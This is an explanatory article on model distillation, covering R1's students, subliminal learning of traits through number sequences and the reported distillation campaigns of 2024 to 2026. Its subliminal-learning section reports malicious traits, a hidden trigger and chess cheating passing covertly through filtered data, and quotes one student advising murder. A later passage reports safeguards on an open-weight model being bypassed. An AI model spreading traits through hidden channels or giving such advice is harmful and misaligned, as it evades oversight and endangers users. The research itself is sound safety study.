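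The comparison may be somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek's method wasn't the best one for this model. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported a score of 50 per cent on the same test, using the same base model and half as many training steps. That was still far below the model's score after training on R1's answers.

### Why imitating ChatGPT had worked so badly

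Two years earlier, many people had hoped to catch up with ChatGPT by fine-tuning open models on its replies. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) on GPT-2 and on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned these models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

At first the results looked excellent. Paid raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, judged about 70 per cent of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with these results in per cent:

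| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's conversations on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. Training on the conversations had made the models worse at factual questions and didn't improve them on tests of programming or general knowledge. They did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA model without this training did so 13 per cent of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81 per cent of the time. When asked how one training method improves on another, an imitator gave a confident overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

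DeepSeek's students trained on nearly 30 times as many tokens, but the kind of data probably mattered more. If ChatGPT answers a question with the name of a minor composer, a student that has never come across the composer can lower its loss by memorising the name, but that doesn't help with the next question. The student also learns to give a name confidently whether or not it has learned the right one. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training a model on answers containing facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess. A worked solution in mathematics, by contrast, breaks a hard problem into steps that the student can mostly do already. The student has to learn to try one approach, check the result and go back if necessary, which helps with many other problems. DeepSeek could also check most of the answers, while nobody had checked the facts in the ChatGPT conversations.

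The students also started with different knowledge. Meta had trained the two LLaMA models on about a trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion, including much more mathematics and code. Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model improved the results far more than additional imitation data did. They concluded that a company with a large lead in pretraining had little to fear from imitators. That was reasonable in 2023, but such a lead offers less protection now that anyone can download capable base models.

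### A thousand worked solutions

A base model that already has most of the necessary knowledge may need very few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then chose 1,000 varied examples from the rest, favouring long solutions.

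The researchers fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-32B that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning when it was about to finish too early raised the score to 56.7. Gemini itself scored 60.0. Training on all 59,000 examples was not much better than training on the chosen thousand, while training on a random thousand was much worse.

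A checking model marked only 53.6 per cent of the thousand solutions as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning, and the training evidently worked. This suggests that the student model could already do the mathematics and was learning to work for longer and check its results, since so many wrong solutions would have been a poor way to teach it mathematics.

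*LIMO* (2025) reports that a Qwen model scored 57.1 per cent on AIME after training on only 817 examples. It proposes that a few good examples can activate any reasoning ability if pretraining has supplied the knowledge. The experiments support this for competition mathematics, which Qwen's pretraining covered heavily, but they are weak evidence about abilities for which little text exists.

The model trained on 800,000 samples still scored higher than the one trained on a thousand. R1's student with 32 billion weights reached 72.6 per cent. The two models had different teachers and slightly different starting points, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference. Some evidence also suggests that large-scale distillation does more than bring out existing abilities. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University let models attempt each problem many times. With enough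 attempts, base models solved at least as many problems as versions trained further with reinforcement learning, which suggests that this training mostly made the models find solutions more reliably. However, a model trained on R1's answers solved problems that its base model did not.

The effect of adding "Wait" is weaker evidence of what the student learned. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined the finding that the *s1* model did better the longer it was allowed to reason. Models showed the same pattern without any distillation, mainly because cutting their reasoning short made them do worse.

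### Students too small for their teachers

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this in pretraining, with students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. They found that the student's loss on ordinary text, L_S, approximately follows

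L_S = L_T + g × (A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ)ᵞ,

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of weights in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor g grows as the teacher gets stronger relative to what the student could have learned by itself.

A better teacher therefore lowers L_T, which helps the student, but raises g, because its probabilities are harder for the student to match. Beyond a certain point, the second effect is larger and a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. More weights or more training data reduce the problem by making the term in brackets smaller.

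Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary pretraining. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student for the same amount of computation, up to an amount that rises with the student's size. With enough text and computation, ordinary pretraining always catches up. If the developer has to train the teacher first and wants only one student, ordinary pretraining is better from the start. So at least in pretraining, distillation saves computation only when the teacher already exists or can train several students.

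Something like the capacity gap also appears when models learn from written solutions, which these experiments did not involve. In 2025, Yuetai Li and colleagues found that models with up to 3 billion weights often learned more from short solutions, or from a smaller teacher, than from a strong model's long solutions.

Training on R1's answers can also produce uneven results. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, compared with 9.3 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. But it scored 33.8 per cent to GPT-4o's 49.9 on graduate-level science questions, where guessing would give 25, and 16.9 to GPT-4o's 32.9 on programming. Science made up only about 1 per cent of the samples, which may explain part of this. Programming made up a quarter of them, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. Alibaba had specialised the student's base model in mathematics,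 and the model was probably too small to hold much other knowledge.

### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

A student model can outperform its teacher if developers select which of the teacher's answers it imitates. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts and the developer keeps only those four solutions. A student that learned to imitate them perfectly would solve the problem every time, while one that perfectly imitated all 16 attempts would, like the teacher, solve it only a quarter of the time.

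This may have happened in R1's own training. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on the same 800,000 samples it used for the smaller students. The fine-tuned model scored 78.1 per cent on AIME, while the version that had written most of the samples scored 74.0. The two models were the same size, so the fine-tuned model was not held back by a smaller capacity. But the difference is only about one problem out of 30, and the fine-tuned model did slightly worse on MATH-500.

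Students have also outperformed their teachers without any selection. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) cites image networks that matched or outperformed teachers of the same capacity, and some of the students that Busbridge and colleagues trained had a lower loss than their teachers. Their formula can't describe these cases because it always gives the student a slightly higher loss than the teacher. A large student that has already learned a lot may not copy all of a weak teacher's mistakes, especially those that follow no pattern.

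After training on a larger model's answers, a student model can also learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not test this on R1's students but expected it to help a lot. In February 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used it to raise the AIME score of R1's smallest student from about 29 to 43 per cent without any more of R1's answers, though the model was still far behind R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists both distillation and reinforcement learning among the methods behind today's open-weight reasoning models.

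DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Its results support at least the first claim. The smaller models needed little compute to learn from R1 because R1, a much larger model, had already learned over millions of attempts which ways of reasoning work.

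## Preferences passed on through number sequences

DeepSeek's smaller models learned to solve problems by training on R1's written solutions. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student model can also pick up traits that its teacher's text never mentions, such as a preference for owls. They called this subliminal learning. It works far better when teacher and student started from the same weights, so what a network learns from data can depend heavily on the network itself.

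### The owl experiment

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. The researchers instructed the teacher to love owls, then repeatedly gave it a few numbers and asked it to continue the list. They collected 30,000 answers and, according to Graphcore Research's summary of the study, *Subliminal Learning*, kept only those consisting of one to ten whole numbers between 0 and 999. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about owls.

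When the researchers asked this student for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without a favourite animal named it 12 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). This comparison is necessary because fine-tuning on almost any data can shift a model's answers to such open questions. The researchers found the same effect with other animals and with trees.

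Trait transfer also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, though not for every trait. GPT-4.1 nano's preference for sequoias passed through numbers but not through code, according to *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*.

Teachers also passed on harmful traits. In one version of the experiment, the researchers used a teacher that gave malicious answers, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from its lists. Students of such teachers still sometimes gave dangerous advice. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from one student's reply to a user who had had enough of her husband.

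### Whether the numbers carry a message

In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the possibility that the filter had missed some references to owls. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not match them to the traits better than chance. The researchers also put the number lists in a model's context instead of training it on them, and this did not produce the preference.

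The most informative control used students built on a different base model. The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 nano to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. If the numbers had encoded "owl" in a way that any capable model could decode, the Qwen model should have been able to learn it too. Among the OpenAI models the researchers tried, the preference passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which an OpenAI developer said had started from the same initial weights.

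This rules out a message that any good reader could understand, such as leftover references to owls, but it doesn't rule out a pattern that affects only networks very similar to the one that produced it.

### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that something like this must happen if the changes are small enough. Suppose teacher and student both start from the weights θ₀, and training the teacher to prefer owls changes its weights by a small amount d. Let J be a table with one row for each of the network's outputs on a list of numbers and one column for each weight, where each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd.

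If the student's loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, its gradient at θ₀ is −JᵀJd. One training step with learning rate η therefore moves the student's weights by

ηJᵀJd.

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, we multiply each entry by the matching entry of d and add up the results. This sum, the inner product, is positive if the two directions broadly agree and negative if they oppose each other. Here it is

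dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η(Jd)ᵀ(Jd) = η‖Jd‖²,

which is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative.

The teacher's weight change altered its outputs through J, and training the student works back through the same J from those outputs to a weight change in the student. This won't recover d exactly, because a few outputs contain little information about billions of weights. But the student's step can't point away from d, whatever the outputs are about. If the teacher came to prefer owls through a small gradient step, d is a direction that lowers the loss on questions about owls, so imitating the teacher's numbers also lowers that loss or, at worst, leaves it unchanged.

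A network with two weights, a and c, shows why the shared start matters. Its owl score is a, and its output on the number task is c × a. Teacher and student both start with a = 1 and c = 2. Training on owls raises the teacher's a to 1.5, which raises its number output from 2 to 3. The student is trained only to match that 3. With the weights in the order (a, c), the teacher's weight change is d = (0.5, 0) and the gradient of the number output at the shared start is J = (2, 1), so Jd = 1. With a learning rate of 0.05, the student's weights change by (0.1, 0.05), which raises its owl score from 1 to 1.1.

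Suppose another student starts with a = 1 and c = −2. Its number output is −2 and needs to move closer to 3. The same training step raises c to −1.75 but lowers a to 0.5. The number output improves to about −0.9, but the owl score halves. Imitating the same numbers can raise or lower the preference in a network whose weights are arranged differently.

### Recognising digits after training on noise

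A small experiment by Cloud and colleagues illustrates the proof with handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora repeated it 100 times with different random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their network had ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the first ten. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on pictures of random noise.

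The student never trained on a digit or on any of the ten digit outputs, yet it recognised 55 per cent of the test digits on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Individual runs varied from 26 to 76 per cent. In a similar test in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a student with the teacher's initial weights reached 75.2 per cent, and one with different initial weights reached 9.5. Training only the layers that all the outputs share worked nearly as well as training the whole network. The teacher's digit training had changed those layers, and the meaningless outputs contained enough information about the changes for the student to reproduce some of them.

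The proof covers only one small step, but these students took about 300. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured whether each imitation step also helped the student recognise digits. On 78 per cent of steps it did, but only slightly, because the step was almost at right angles to the direction that would improve digit recognition. When the researchers removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent, although the student learned the meaningless outputs as well as before. So most of what the student learned about digits came from slight improvements that added up over many steps.

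### Replications and rival explanations

Other researchers have found the effect in open-weight models, whose training they can control. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B with a preference for cats. The share of answers naming cats rose from 3.1 to 91.1 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

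But the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in Qwen and Google's Gemma but not in Llama 3.1. (LoRA is a common kind of adapter.) The effect was usually strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the text around the question. One student was trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which states the model's name and maker. It named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers with that instruction and 12.9 per cent without it, compared with 8.9 per cent before training.

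Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, found that large adapters and full fine-tuning passed on the preference just as well if the student had more examples, so "artifact" is probably too strong a word. The extra examples had to be new ones, since training on 10,000 examples forty times worked less well than training on 25,800 twice.

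There are several explanations of how numbers affect a preference for animals. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues point out that a model has far more tokens than dimensions to represent them, so unrelated tokens have to share space. Raising the probability of "owl" can then also raise that of "087", and vice versa. When they told a Qwen model that it loved the number 23, its preference for cats rose from 1 to 90 per cent. However, excluding unlikely tokens from the teacher's lists reduced the owl effect in GPT-4.1 nano only from 60 to about 28 per cent. Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect persists without such linked tokens, and traced it to the few places in the lists where teachers with different favourite animals would choose different numbers.

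*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains more of the evidence. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, similar to those UNLOCK transfers from one model to another. This shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student trained to write the same numbers develops a similar shift. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote, its students picked up almost none of the preference. The explanation also applies to teachers that were only given an instruction, whose weights never changed and to which the proof doesn't directly apply.

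Blank and colleagues think transfer between different models fails because each model represents cats along different axes. The effect of "cat" on a model's choice of numbers may be little more than an accident of its weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this by showing that transfer became stronger when random noise, which should create more such accidents, was added to the weights that teacher and student shared.

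The preference a student learns can be less specific than its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when a teacher had a favourite colour, its students often came to prefer related colours as well.

### Exceptions between different base models

The teacher and student do not strictly need to start from the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of Pythia, a small open-weight language model, that differed in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They trained many students on number lists and counted how often a student was more likely to name the teacher's preferred animal than any student in the control group was. The last column gives the median gain in those runs, in percentage points.

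| Student compared with teacher | Successful runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Some of the preference passed to unrelated models, but usually very little. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. The gap between same-model and different-model transfer was smaller in a second family, OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 points when they were different.

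Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number, a simpler pattern than earlier work had suggested. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that preserved only these frequencies. Between copies of the same model, the lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Two models trained on similar text may associate some of the same numbers with the same animals, which could account for the weak transfer between them.

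Traits pass between different models more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites research in which a teacher model's traits reached a different model when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. This is less surprising than transfer through numbers, because even filtered prose can contain hints of a preference that many models can learn from.

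In the clearest comparison, from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. The researchers then trained another copy of Qwen and a Llama model on those sequences with the same settings. After training, the Qwen copy named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. The Llama model did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 before training.

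The data therefore records how one network's outputs changed, and a model trained on it needs similar weights to pick up the preference. A file of weights, by contrast, contains the preference itself. R1's worked solutions could teach both Qwen and Llama models because far more models can follow a written solution than share a particular set of weights.

### From preferences to skills

A student that picks up a preference for owls has little to learn. It already knows what owls are and how to name them, so it only has to choose them more often. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the original researchers, tests whether skills can be passed on in the same way.

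Researchers trained a Qwen model to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 to 95.2 per cent. This teacher then answered 11,000 general requests unrelated to spelling or counting. A copy of the original model, which had not been trained to count letters, was trained on these answers, and its accuracy at counting letters rose to 59.8 per cent. A student from another family, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent after training on such answers, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9 per cent, so it was capable of learning the skill.

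The Qwen student could already count letters to some extent. To test a new skill, the researchers created a tiny network with 420 random weights that turned four numbers into four others. A teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn to predict the network's outputs, and its predictions then accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in them. After the student trained on unrelated word lists and general answers from this teacher, its predictions accounted for 38 per cent. A linear formula fitted to the examples accounted for 27 per cent, so the student had learned only a little about the function.

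Even this required access to the teacher's probabilities for possible next words. A student trained only on the teacher's words learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions accounted for none of the variation. The researchers also passed on a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat at chess, though both were again weaker in the student than in the teacher.

Skills can therefore pass from one model to another through unrelated data, but so far only in part, and in these tests only to a copy of the teacher's base model. A developer that trains the next version of its model on the current version's outputs may unintentionally meet that condition. A competitor that starts from a different base model and sees only the written answers has to learn mainly from the content of those answers.

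## The distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

Several Chinese AI companies are in that competitor's position. They have their own base models but no access to the weights of Claude or GPT. American companies and government agencies say the Chinese companies have trained on those models' answers since at least late 2024, against the owners' terms. The time they take to catch up is therefore a rough measure of how fast capability passes between companies that share no weights. It is rough because most of the evidence about the campaigns comes from the companies that complain about them, and because a follower can also catch up in other ways.

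### The reported campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and Claude's answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread the requests over many accounts. They mostly wanted examples of coding, software tool use and multi-step reasoning, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive abilities.

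During MiniMax's campaign, Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its requests to that model. A competitor can evidently start collecting a new model's answers within a day of its release, though it still has to train on them.

Other American developers complained in the same month, February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI wrote to a US House committee about DeepSeek's efforts to "free-ride" on American models. Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

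The numbers grew during the year, and in September Anthropic named seven companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in fourteen days of July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, in June and July. Anthropic attributed the most to Alibaba, over 151 million between May and July with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, as The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* also reports.

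These counts are a poor measure of how much the companies' models learned. According to Anthropic, some of the exchanges were requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers that the two companies passed on to Claude. The content of the examples can also matter more than their number. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were as long on average as the samples R1 wrote for its student models, they totaled about 800 million tokens, less than a fifth of R1's dataset. But 150,000 is still 150 times the number of examples that nearly doubled a Qwen model's score on competition mathematics.

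All these figures come from the American companies. SCSP, a Washington think tank, wants stronger protection against distillation, but its report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* calls the counts allegations that nobody has independently verified.

Chinese publications provide evidence of distillation that doesn't depend on the accusers. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents from China. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and produced 10,750 bilingual examples for fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller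 Qwen models. These papers show that some researchers write openly about using distillation, but they don't show how much of it happens in secret.

### An advisory with impossible dates

The US government went further than the companies. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu and calls distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

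The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the companies' work. Both are good evidence that the companies valued the answers. But whether distillation was the core of their work also depends on how good their models would have been without it, which can't be determined from the size of a campaign.

The advisory lists twelve American models from which DeepSeek took data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The release dates of those models don't fit this account.

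| Period | DeepSeek's releases | Listed American models released in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2024 | V3 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |
| January 2025 | R1 | none |
| February to May 2025 | updates of V3 and R1 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July and August 2025 | V3.1 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
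| December 2025 | V3.2 | none |

(The advisory has "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which presumably mean GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano.)

At most three of the twelve listed models existed when DeepSeek released R1. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, almost seven months after R1, and could have contributed only to V3.1 or later versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, the same day as V3.2-Exp, so the earliest version it could have helped to train is the V3.2 released in December. Both came out after the period given in the advisory, which ends in mid-2025. Either that period is too short or the list mixes up generations of DeepSeek's models.

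The three early models are also unlikely sources of R1's reasoning ability because, unlike R1, they don't reason at length before answering. The obvious source would have been o1, which is not among the twelve. DeepSeek may still have trained on OpenAI's answers in 2024, as OpenAI alleges, but the list doesn't support the claim that DeepSeek copied the reasoning ability that made R1 famous.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of 5.6 million dollars misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. The figure does leave out a great deal, but DeepSeek probably paid little for the answers it collected. In late 2024, OpenAI charged 10 dollars per million tokens of GPT-4o output, so even 10 billion tokens would have cost 100,000 dollars. OpenAI paid far more than that to develop GPT-4o.

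The advisory claims that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 dates from June 2026, and Kimi K3 was out by September, when Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) discussed it. The claim is possible if Moonshot was still training K3 in June, and the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to the company fall in about the right months. But the two models were at most three and a half months apart. Moonshot could have fine-tuned K3 on Fable 5's answers, but it would hardly have had time to collect them and then pretrain a large model on them.

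### The replies

China has publicly rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Bloomberg. Chinese officials took a softer line in private, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. The official said that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

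Moonshot has denied that it developed its models through distillation. Zhipu did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October.

The most important disagreement is over how much distillation helped Chinese models. The same American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security published a more cautious version of the American view, that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. The evidence supports this last claim, but the other two go beyond it.

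Critics also point out that American companies have taken other people's work. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases in New York. American companies have also reportedly used Chinese models' outputs. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, generated early training data for its model Inkling using several models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, Thinking Machines could get its outputs without deceiving anyone.

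### What the defences have achieved

Developers can look for unusual patterns of use, close accounts, share information about campaigns, and show users a summary instead of the model's full reasoning. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* gave "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data taken by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that the number of reasoning tokens extracted had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100, which is the same range.

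Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the count falls if a company stops distilling but also if it learns to look like ordinary customers. Even after the fall, a lot of data could still be extracted. If the fall applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain. Even the lower number is nearly twice the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1.

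OpenAI has reported similar progress. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign it found that began in early July and aimed to extract its models' hidden reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported tests in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against the new GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. These tests used OpenAI's own attackers, and real attackers may find other methods.

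OpenAI also tested how much a student model gains from a teacher model's hidden reasoning. It trained two copies of the same pretrained model on the teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other's was limited to what users normally see, which includes the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools.

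After fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after both students went through reinforcement learning, that student led only when the models could use the largest amount of computation tested for each answer, and did worse than the other with less. OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The result also suggests that the limit is modest, since a follower can make up for much of the hidden reasoning by doing its own reinforcement learning.

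Distillers may also switch to another company's models when one company strengthens its defences. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their newest models after Anthropic tightened its protection. The report is based on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical evidence for it. Distillers can also buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with American models, which the developers can't easily prevent by closing accounts.

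### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a lag as the time between a leader's model reaching a certain score and a follower's model matching it. If the best American model scores 60 on a test in January and the best Chinese model first scores 60 in June, the lag is five months.

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind the best models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. A December estimate in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put China's best models about six and a half months behind American models across dozens of tests. These estimates compare different groups of models on different tests, so they don't show that the lag grew after May.

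The time by which an open-weight model lags behind the leading models is close to the whole delay before a capability becomes generally available. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware to run them can copy them exactly within minutes or hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish by itself. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). A US government centre that tests AI models judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

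The skill spread without the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic had warned in February that distilled models would probably lack the original model's safeguards. But a company can also leave safeguards out of a model it trains without copying another, so weak safeguards are not evidence of copying.

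SCSP tracked the gap between American and Chinese models over a longer period using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score. By its approximate readings, Chinese models were 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 points behind in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The best American score rose from about 142 in January 2025 to Fable 5's 163 in June 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, the 5-point gap equals about four months of progress.

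This history fits poorly with the view that distillation was the main reason the gap narrowed. Most of the narrowing happened before 2025, and the advisory dates the campaigns from late 2024. The gap then tripled in ten months, even though, if the advisory is right, DeepSeek and others were distilling by then. But Chinese developers may have trained on American answers earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have grown more without the campaigns. SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and recognises that Chinese engineers have made real advances.

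### How the same lag could arise without copying

A follower has a head start even if it never sees the leader's answers. It can read published methods and knows from the leader's product that a goal is achievable, so it wastes less effort on dead ends. After DeepSeek explained how it had trained R1, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published a better version of the method within two months. Engineers also take their knowledge with them when they change employers. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the world's leading AI researchers took their first degree at a Chinese university, and a growing number now stay in China to work. It also stresses that Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips.

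Two companies that use similar chips and read the same papers will improve together, and a simple calculation shows what lag to expect. Suppose that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows fourfold each year and that better methods make each operation three times as effective. These rates are close to estimates that Epoch AI published in 2024. Effective computing power then grows 4 × 3 = 12 times a year. Suppose also that a follower knows all the leader's methods but always has k times less computing power. It reaches the leader's present level once its effective computing power has grown k times, which takes

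ln k / ln 12 years.

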